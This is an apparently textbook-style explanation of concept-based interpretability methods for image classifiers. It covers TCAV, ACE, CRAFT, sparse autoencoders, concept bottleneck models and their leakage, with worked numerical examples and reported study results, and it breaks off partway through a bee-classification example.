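Imagine a layer with only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Two striped pictures give (4, 3) and (5, 2), and two random pictures give (1, 1) and (0, 3). The sum 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ is 5.0 and 5.2 for the striped pictures and 1.4 and 1.8 for the random ones, so the line 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3.5 separates them. The line's coefficients give the concept vector, (0.8, 0.6). The engineer now takes five photographs of zebras.

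| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| B | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| C | (−1.0, 1.0) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| E | (1.5, −1.0) | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so photograph B adds as much as photograph A. The gradients differ between photographs because the later layers are not linear. At the last layer, where the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, every photograph has the same gradient, so the TCAV score for a single concept vector can only be 0 or 1.

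A program can fit a separator even when the "concept" pictures are a random assortment, and the resulting vector will still have a TCAV score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues fit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" despite its high score for zebras.

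Passing the test shows only that the result is stable. An average score of 0.52 can pass if the scores vary little between runs. The test also doesn't show that the vector represents the concept the engineer had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the vector had picked up the suits in the example pictures.

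Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for "fire engine", while others exposed a bias, such as the importance of "female" for "apron". A medical network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

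Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" and "cucumber" on photographs and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. All four had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

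Fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is serious evidence against heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because they never judged from TCAV scores.

### Letting a program find the concepts

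An engineer who never suspects flowers will never collect pictures of flowers for TCAV. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE, or Automated Concept-based Explanation, to find concepts without such a suspicion. It works on one class at a time:

1. A program cuts about 50 photographs of the class into segments of three sizes, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
2. It enlarges each segment to the size the network expects and records its activations at a late layer.
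3. It groups segments with similar activations and discards those that fit their group poorly.
4. It computes a TCAV score for each group.

Researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For "police van", the important concepts included tyres and the police logo, but not asphalt, although almost every picture contained some. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures of basketball and found jerseys in 48.

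They also pasted segments from each class's four most important groups onto a blank image at random. For 20 of the classes, the network correctly labeled more than 80% of these scrambled pictures. A few pieces of zebra skin can be enough for the network to label a picture "zebra", even without the animal's outline.

The groups were easy to recognise. Thirty people correctly identified the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But they often disagreed about what to call a group. When they described one in a single word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters because someone who reads "face" will expect the network to ignore a person seen from behind.

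ACE puts each segment in one group, although a patch of a photograph can show several things at once. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, break the activations into parts instead. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which restates the method, divides the network at one layer into a part that computes activations from the picture and a part that computes the answer from them. The activations must not be negative, as in any layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. A program then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find a short list of concept vectors, also without negative numbers, that can be added in different amounts to approximate the activations of every patch.

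Suppose the vectors for "dirt" and "trousers" are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A patch with activations (6, 2, 5) then contains three units of dirt and two of trousers, because 3 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (6, 2, 5). None of the numbers are negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other, and people can read the result as a list of parts. To measure a concept's importance, the program varies the amounts and records how much the class score changes. If a concept seems to mix several things, the program can split it by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer.

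In Fel and colleagues' best example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the label to two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people shovelling snow often wear ski pants. The training images probably included no astronauts' trousers. This explanation is convincing, and a heatmap could not have provided it. But the factorisation produces only lists of numbers, and "ski pants" is a person's interpretation of the image patches associated with one of those lists.

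### Sparse autoencoders

Many vision transformers have negative activations, so CRAFT can't be used on them. Researchers have increasingly turned to sparse autoencoders, which were first developed for language models. Sparse autoencoders address polysemanticity, in which a single activation rises for several unrelated things, such as wheels and dogs' eyes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network represents more features than it has activations, so it represents each feature as a direction across many activations.

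A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In a simple version, an encoder turns the activations a into feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

z = max(0, W(a − b)), â = Dz + b

Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D and b to make the following total as small as possible:

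‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty on the feature strengths, weighted by λ.

For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and b is zero, the decoder can rebuild them exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also rebuild them exactly from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. If this pattern occurs often enough, the list will include a direction for it.

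The penalty favors short descriptions, whether or not people can understand them. Researchers usually want a sparse autoencoder to have many features that point in nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that these properties may be necessary for features to match human concepts but are not sufficient.

Studies have nevertheless found many recognisable features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of model, including the image network DINOv2 and the multimodal model LLaVA. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to tell types of aircraft apart, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its last set of activations. Several features matched visible parts of aircraft. Sharma blurred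 patches and suppressed some features to see how the class scores changed, which is a better guide to importance than looking at the patches. Some features still had mixed meanings, and their locations were only approximate.

### How a feature gets its name

The features come without names. A researcher usually finds the patches where a feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common.

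Interpreting a vision transformer's feature by the image patches where it is strongest can mislead, because every layer mixes information from the whole picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they call "Despair" that was strongest on a patch of floor in the background. They traced its activation back to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. To check the method, they started with a blank image and put patches back one at a time. Features recovered faster when they put back the patches found by tracing than when they put back the patches where the features were strongest.

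Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Before layer 9, very few responded most strongly at a location far from the part of the picture that activated them. At layer 22, about 14 did. They admit that such judgments are subjective.

Even when a feature is located correctly, its name can mislead. The feature labeled "Despair" reportedly responds only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. A reader will expect "Despair" to respond to someone weeping on a bench, so "spilled pills with a frowning face" would be a safer name.

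One way to test a name is to predict the feature from it, much as people in a simulatability test predict a classifier's label. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this:

1. A captioning model describes each patch of a picture in words.
2. A language model reads the captions from five pictures in which a feature is strong, along with the feature's strength on each patch, and proposes a name.
3. A language model reads the name and the captions from ten more pictures, five in which the feature is strong and five random ones, and predicts the strength on every patch.
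4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths.

The researchers checked the procedure with a user study, then compared its scores with common measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations or how similar the pictures that most strongly activate a feature are. These measures correlated neither with the naming score nor with one another, so improving one of them doesn't necessarily make the features easier to understand. The naming score can also be too generous to broad names. Most random pictures lack the feature altogether, so a name like "bird" may still predict fairly well for a feature that responds to red beaks.

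### Different pictures, different names

The name also depends on which pictures the researcher has available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once using ADE20k, with 19,733 photographs, and once using Pascal, with 10,103. People had labelled the objects in both collections.

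NetDissect names each neuron (here, one of the network's filters) after the labelled object that best overlaps the places where the neuron is active. In one paper, 60 of 123 neurons, or 69 by the count in its appendix, got very different names from two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the method's threshold for both names, so most were not simply neurons with two meanings. The threshold is an overlap of only 4%, and neuron 239 was named "pool table" with an overlap of 7%.

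TCAV's concept vectors also changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each collection to compute vectors for 32 concepts, then compared each concept's vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.078, even though the vectors identified their concepts well. With hundreds of activations, many different directions can separate the same pictures, and the class score may rise along one and fall along another.

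Dogs appear in 12.0% of the photographs in the Pascal collection but 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and bedrooms in Pascal tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to those the classifier was trained on. To measure the mismatch, they refitted the classifier's last layer to copy its own answers on each collection. The refitted layer matched 75.7% of the answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use all the activations, not just named concepts.

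### Reading an explanation made of concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well people use such explanations. They taught participants with an example in which six concepts explain the label "golf course". The reader ticks the concepts that a photograph shows, adds up their weights, then adds a constant that balances the scores of different labels. One photograph shows a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall.

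| Concept | Weight for "golf course" | Points for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.61 | 0 |
| Sky | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Person | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Road | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Wall | −1.75 | 0 |
| Building | −1.94 | −1.94 |
| Constant | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Total | | 3.78 |

The same calculation for "street" gives 2.11 + 2.06 + 1.50 − 0.88 + 1.04 = 5.83. This is the higher score, so the reader should expect the classifier to predict "street". A small mistake can change this result. If the reader also ticked "grass" because of a narrow verge, the score for "golf course" would rise to 6.39 and exceed the score for "street", unless grass changed the street score as well.

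A program fitted the weights so that the sums would match the classifier's answers on labelled photographs, without using the classifier's activations. Grass may therefore have a large weight only because it tends to appear with something else that the classifier uses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason for doubt. If a classifier recognises a bathroom by its bathtub, the bathtub should be easier to learn than the bathroom. They fitted linear models to a network's activations and scored how well each concept could be learned, with 100% as a perfect score. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3% and "bathtub" 11.1%, and the other four main concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" also scored lower than the scene. The network therefore probably doesn't identify the bathtub first and then infer the room, but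 it may still use bathtubs, because a network can combine several weak cues into a reliable answer.

In the main study, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs, ticked the concepts they saw, and predicted which of four scenes the classifier would choose. One group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
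|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Concepts helped people at most slightly more than examples did, even though the study used only photographs for which anyone who identified every concept correctly would have made the right prediction. People missed more concepts as the list grew longer, but their predictions hardly changed.

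The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on people's stated preferences. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Nobody tried the prediction task with more than 32, so the study doesn't show at what number performance would collapse. But some of the methods it examined use more than a thousand concepts, and it seems unlikely that anyone would mark that many by hand.

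### Aiming for concepts that are clear and faithful

ACE produces recognisable segments, but it has to enlarge them and fill in the space around them, which can disturb the network's response. It also discards segments without recording how much of the network's behaviour goes with them. MCD, or Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery, keeps a full account of the class score, but it marks blocky regions that people find hard to tell apart. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, published in 2025, combined the two approaches in a method called HU-MCD:

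1. The Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, cuts up 400 photographs of a class.
2. The program runs the classifier on each segment with a modified calculation that ignores the blank area around it, so the segment keeps its size.
3. It groups segments with similar activations and represents each group by several directions instead of one.
4. It assigns whatever part of the activations the concepts do not cover to a remainder.

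The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. If a bee score of 7.0 consists of 2.5 from wings, 3.0 from flowers and 1.5 from the remainder, the user can see that the concepts leave 1.5 unexplained.

Forty-one people matched a highlighted region of a picture to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70.2% of the time when the concepts came from HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. Guessing would give 20%. ACE did much better on a similar task in the ConEx study described earlier, so these percentages are best compared only within a study. One of the concepts HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was human hands, which are probably a background cue.

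The Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had drawn, which helps explain why its segments make sense to people. But those outlines don't depend on the classifier, which may respond to features that don't match them. To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues removed concepts from pictures, starting with the most important. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's ranking than with ACE's or MCD's. When they started from a blank picture and added concepts, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD.

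### Can the concepts reproduce the answer?

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that such removal tests are unreliable. Nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others, and a picture with parts removed may be so unlike the training pictures that the network's response means little.

Their alternative, SURF, tests whether the concepts and their importances account for the network's answer. If they do, multiplying each concept's strength by its importance and adding the results should give the class score. SURF does this for every class and measures the error in two ways. The first is the average difference between these sums and the network's scores. The second converts both sets of scores into probabilities and finds the share of probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the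 network does. Suppose the network gives bee 0.7, fly 0.2 and wasp 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the error is half their sum, 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested SURF on explanations whose quality they knew. When they used the network's own final weights as concepts and importances, the probability error was 0. It rose to 0.862 when the importances were random, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure, introduced with the factorisation method ICE, gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it does not use importances.

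They then used each method to find five concepts per class in a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into about 100 kinds of object. The table shows the main results, with the random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
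| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Most of the methods nearly always pick the network's top class, so a developer who checked only that would call them faithful. Their probabilities are much less accurate, and CRAFT's error is almost as large as that of random concepts. Scale may explain part of this error. CRAFT's importances measure how much each concept affects the class score, and they are not obviously meant as weights in a sum. If the sums are too small for every class, the probabilities come out nearly equal and the error is large even when the classes are in the right order. But the order was also poor, with a correlation between the explanation's ranking of the classes and the network's of 0.07 for CRAFT and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

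Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE also use a remainder to make their explanations add up, and users can't interpret that remainder.

SURF covers only the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum, so it cannot evaluate explanations based on earlier layers. It also does not measure how clear an explanation is. The sparse autoencoder did best, but the comparison did not test whether people could understand its five features per class.

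As concepts were added, CRAFT and ICE improved only slightly or got worse, while the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, which are easier for people to keep track of. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD still put 38% of the probability on the wrong classes.

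## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

An engineer who uses named concepts to explain a finished classifier can't be sure that the classifier relies on them. She can instead build a concept bottleneck model, which computes the label only from its scores for named concepts.

The design is older than today's networks, which overtook its early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple way to convert an ordinary image network. By May 2026, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, could review more than 100 papers on the idea.

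### How the label follows from the concepts

An engineer converts a network by resizing one layer to have one number per concept and training each number to match what people have recorded about the training pictures. Every training picture therefore needs a list of its concepts as well as its species, but the model predicts both for new pictures.

Suppose a small model uses three concepts to tell cormorants from loons. It is given a photograph of a young cormorant with a pale belly, facing the camera so that the hook of its beak is hard to see. The model scores each concept from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and, in its last step, multiplies each score by a weight for each species.

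| Concept | Score | Weight for cormorant | Weight for loon | Points for cormorant | Points for loon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| White belly | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spotted back | 0.3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The model returns "loon". A birdwatcher reading the table sees that the beak's score is too low and changes it from 0.2 to 1. The beak now adds 3.0 points for the cormorant and takes 2.0 from the loon. The totals become 2.2 and −0.4, and the label changes to "cormorant". She only had to recognise a hooked beak to make this correction, even if she didn't know the species.

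The correction changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting a wrong score for knee swelling can improve a model's estimate of how severe the arthritis is, even though making a knee swell would not give anyone arthritis.

### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

- In independent training, the first step learns to predict concepts from pictures, and the last step learns to predict labels from the true concepts that people recorded.
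- In sequential training, the first step learns in the same way, but the last step learns from the scores that the first step produces, so it can adapt to their errors.
- In joint training, a program adjusts both steps at once to make a single total as small as possible.

For one picture, the total in joint training is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here g computes concept scores from the picture x, and f computes the label from those scores. The true label is y, and cⱼ is the true value of concept j. L_Y and L_C measure how wrong the label and each concept are, and λ sets how much the concept errors count toward the total. If the label's error is 0.4 and the concept errors add up to 0.6, the total is 1.0 when λ is 1, but only 0.406 when λ is 0.01. In the second case, the concept errors add only 0.006 to the total, so they have little effect on training.

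The researchers tested the methods on two tasks. One was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The knee column gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes more weight.

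| Training | Birds given the wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points when classifying birds but did not reduce it when grading knees. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade knees, so those concepts probably leave out little that matters. The 112 bird properties may not be enough to separate 200 species.

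Named concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds during training. But the joint bottleneck still made more than twice as many errors as on the original photographs, so the background evidently affected the concept scores too.

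### What corrections achieve

In Koh and colleagues' correction experiments, a program, not an expert, replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts had been replaced, because its last step had learned from true values. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its last step had learned from scores that had diverged from the concepts they were named after.

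How much corrections helped also depended on the form of the last step, which for the knees was a small three-layer network. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single weighted sum, like the one in the cormorant example, corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. This is awkward because the weighted sum is the version a person can check.

On the birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially after several corrections. It made the corrections in random order, which wasted many of them. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing the corrections well could cut the error to less than a tenth of what the usual procedure left after the same number of corrections, although the benefit varied a lot with how the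 concepts were grouped.

The bird results are also optimistic because the corrections gave away part of the answer. People's notes on individual birds were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the typical concepts of its species. If more than half of the crows in the collection were labelled as having black wings, all of them were. A "correction" therefore supplied a fact about the species, as long as the relevant part of the bird was visible. A birdwatcher would instead report what she saw in the photograph, and would sometimes be wrong.

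### How a concept score can carry the answer

Male cardinals and male summer tanagers both have red wings. A model whose only concept is "red wing" should be unable to tell them apart, because the concept's true value is 1 for both. But suppose joint training produces a network that scores cardinals' wings 0.9 and tanagers' wings 0.7. The last step computes 10 × score − 8 and returns "cardinal" if the result is positive. Cardinals get 1 and tanagers get −1, so the model classifies every bird correctly.

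Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. The difference between "red wing" scores of 0.9 and 0.7 might come from the cardinal's crest, its beak or the bushes behind it. An accuracy check would not reveal this, because both scores round to 1 and count as correct. A user would read that the bird is a cardinal because its wing is red, which correctly describes the bird but not how the model reached its answer.

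Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to make the label wrong. If the classifier scores a tanager's red wing at 0.7, a birdwatcher might reasonably raise the score to 1, since the wing is red. This changes the result from −1 to 2 and makes a correct label wrong.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence that this happens in practice. For each of the ten concepts, they trained a knee model with only that concept. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value.

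| How the grade was predicted from one concept | Lowest error across the ten concepts | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the concept | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Independent model | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Joint model | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The joint model's error was 0.42 with all ten concepts, and it did nearly as well with only one, even when that concept revealed little about the grade. It must have used its single score to pass on other information about the grade. A continuous score can record how narrow a joint is more finely than a doctor's whole-number rating, but that doesn't explain the result, because the sequential model's scores were also continuous and it gained very little from them.

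Similar results come from tests in which the concepts are useless by design. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on pictures that contain neither digit. Both concepts are always absent, so their true values don't help with the classification, but scores between 0 and 1 can still encode the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy on two artificial test sets of this kind. When the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected when the concepts are uninformative.

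A network can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They suspect that heatmaps may be poorly suited to showing which part of the image a network used. Their result is still plausible, because all birds of a species had the same recorded concepts, so a network that recognised the species from its head could have predicted the wing pattern without using the wing. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes work by other researchers in which models still gave a concept a score after its part of the picture had been covered up.

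### Attempts to stop leakage

The simplest fix for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the last step. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that a model with rounded scores cannot leak if its concepts are also trained separately from the label. Without separate training, a network could still wrongly score a concept as absent for every tanager, and the last step could learn to identify tanagers from that error. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may be a problem whatever form the scores take.

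Margeloiu and colleagues think independent training may be the only method that works as intended. Its last step is trained without the predicted scores, so it cannot learn to use a hidden signal in them. On the birds, however, the error rate was about four percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training. Some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage, and that part would be lost if the leakage were removed.

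The design assumes that the concepts contain everything in the picture that bears on the label. Knab and colleagues point out that when they don't, the missing information is either lost or leaks through. Some designs include this information openly, through extra unnamed concepts or a direct connection from the picture to the label, but this weakens the explanation. Koh and colleagues note that a person can no longer cleanly correct "red wing", because the direct connection may also carry information about the wing.

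Other designs represent each concept with a list of numbers or a range of probable values. These hold more information than a single number, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that lists tend to make leakage worse. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) supports this warning with a comparison of four designs. It measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does.

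| Design | Leakage about the label |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| A list of numbers for each concept (CEM) | 0.098 |
| A range of probable values (ProbCBM) | 0.108 |
| Label predicted from the picture (ECBM) | 0.002 |

The comparison used one training run per design, so small differences mean little. ECBM's leakage score is low only because its concepts don't determine the label. A low score is therefore desirable only if the label depends on the concepts.

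Several other measures of leakage appeared in 2025. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well predicted and true concepts reveal the label, starting with the concepts that should be least relevant. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests its measure mainly on artificial data, where the amount of leaked information can be controlled. All of these measures require the true concepts, which are missing when a language model wrote the list of concepts.

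### Concepts from language models

Recording 112 properties for thousands of birds is slow, so many recent systems generate the concepts automatically. LaBo and Label-free CBM, both from 2023, use a language model to list features of each class. They then use CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to score how well each feature fits a picture. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) observe in *Concepts from Representations* that such lists often include features no photograph can show, such as the taste of a food.

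*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also takes its concepts from a language model, but uses an object detector to find which ones appear in each training picture. Its system, MM-CBM, scores each concept for the picture and for the name of each class, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the five largest products.

Gong and colleagues start from the network instead. Their system, PCBM-ReD, works as follows:

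1. A sparse autoencoder finds features in CLIP's activations.
2. A multimodal model describes the pictures in which each feature is strongest, and a language model turns the descriptions into short names.
3. The language model discards names that are hard to see, irrelevant to the task or about the background.
4. A program selects the names whose CLIP activations can best be combined to rebuild the activations of the pictures.
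5. For each new picture, it approximates the activations with a few of these names, throws away the remainder, and computes the label from the approximation.

The table compares these systems with an ordinary weighted sum of CLIP's activations. All of them use the same version of CLIP.

| System | 200 bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| LaBo | 81.9% | 84.0% |
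| MM-CBM | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| PCBM-ReD | 84.8% | 84.5% |

Across 11 sets of pictures, PCBM-ReD was on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary weighted sum. MM-CBM lost an average of 3.9 points across seven sets. By this measure, classifiers could decide through named concepts with little loss of accuracy by 2026.

These classifiers lose more accuracy when the explanation has to be short. Using an older version of CLIP, Label-free CBM named 62.4% of the birds correctly in Gong and colleagues' comparison. It named 31.4% correctly in Shi and colleagues' comparison, which limited each system to about five concepts per decision. The choice of vocabulary also affects accuracy. With 15,000 general-purpose concepts and no training on the bird pictures, MM-CBM classified 36.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary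 lacked the details that distinguish one species from another.

#### Accurate labels with the wrong names

A classifier can be highly accurate even if its concepts are named wrongly. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its score for "cardinal" is 2a₁. An engineer defines two new scores, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, and arbitrarily names them "crest" and "long tail". Adding them gives 2a₁, so the classifier is exactly as accurate as before, but it now appears to use crests and long tails. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with many randomly chosen "concepts" stayed highly accurate for this reason.

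The same doubt applies to PCBM-ReD, because it selects concepts for their ability to reconstruct the original activations. One of its explanations for a photograph of a Tibetan terrier begins with "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The label is correct, but Tibetan terriers aren't striped, so the score is very unlikely to measure what the name describes. Discarding names that mention the background has a similar weakness, because information about the background may remain in the activations and be scored under another name.

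Thirty-nine volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher than those of two alternatives. Shi and colleagues also asked people which explanations they preferred, and asked AI models in a separate test. Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, so raters can favour one that uses a mislabelled score when the score's name happens to fit the picture.

Shi and colleagues' correction experiment is better evidence. They raised the scores of the concepts recorded as present in each test picture, and accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled which score belonged to which name, the same procedure reduced accuracy to 53.5%, so the names had some connection with the scores. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. For the training pictures, the researchers had used the object detector to look only for concepts listed for the correct class. If they recorded the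 test pictures the same way, each correction also gave the model information about the correct class.

### Expert rules for a finished classifier

An entomologist's explanation usually says how the features combine, and often mentions what is missing. A bumble bee, for example, has a fuzzy body but no dense hair on its hind legs. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present a system called FLUENT that adds such rules to a classifier without changing its answers. They tested it on photographs of three groups of bees:

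| Group | Expert's rule |
|---|---|
| Bumble bee | Fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs |
| Hairy leg bee | Fuzzy body, and dense hair on the hind legs |
| Green metallic sweat bee | Green head and thorax, and pollen on the hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs |

FLUENT uses the classifier's label together with separate predictors that give a yes or no for each concept. All of them make mistakes, so the researchers first measure how often, using labelled pictures. FLUENT then gives each rule r a score:

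w(r) = P(label given | class of r) × Σ Π P(answer for cᵢ | cᵢ) × P(cᵢ)

The first factor is how often the classifier gives this label to members of the rule's class. The product has one term for each concept in the rule: how often the predictor gives this answer when the concept is in the state the rule requires, times how common that state is. The sum covers the different ways to satisfy a rule that allows alternatives, which none of the bee rules do. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score and reports that rule's share of the total score as a confidence.

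In a hypothetical example, the classifier labels a photograph "bumble bee", although the predictors detect both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. The classifier gives this label to 90% of bumble bees and 10% of hairy leg bees. The hair predictor detects dense hair in 95% of bees that have it and 20% of bees that don't, and 40% of bees have dense hair. We can leave out the fuzzy body because it counts equally for both rules, and the sweat bee because it fits badly.

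- Bumble bee rule: 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.108
- Hairy leg bee rule: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.038

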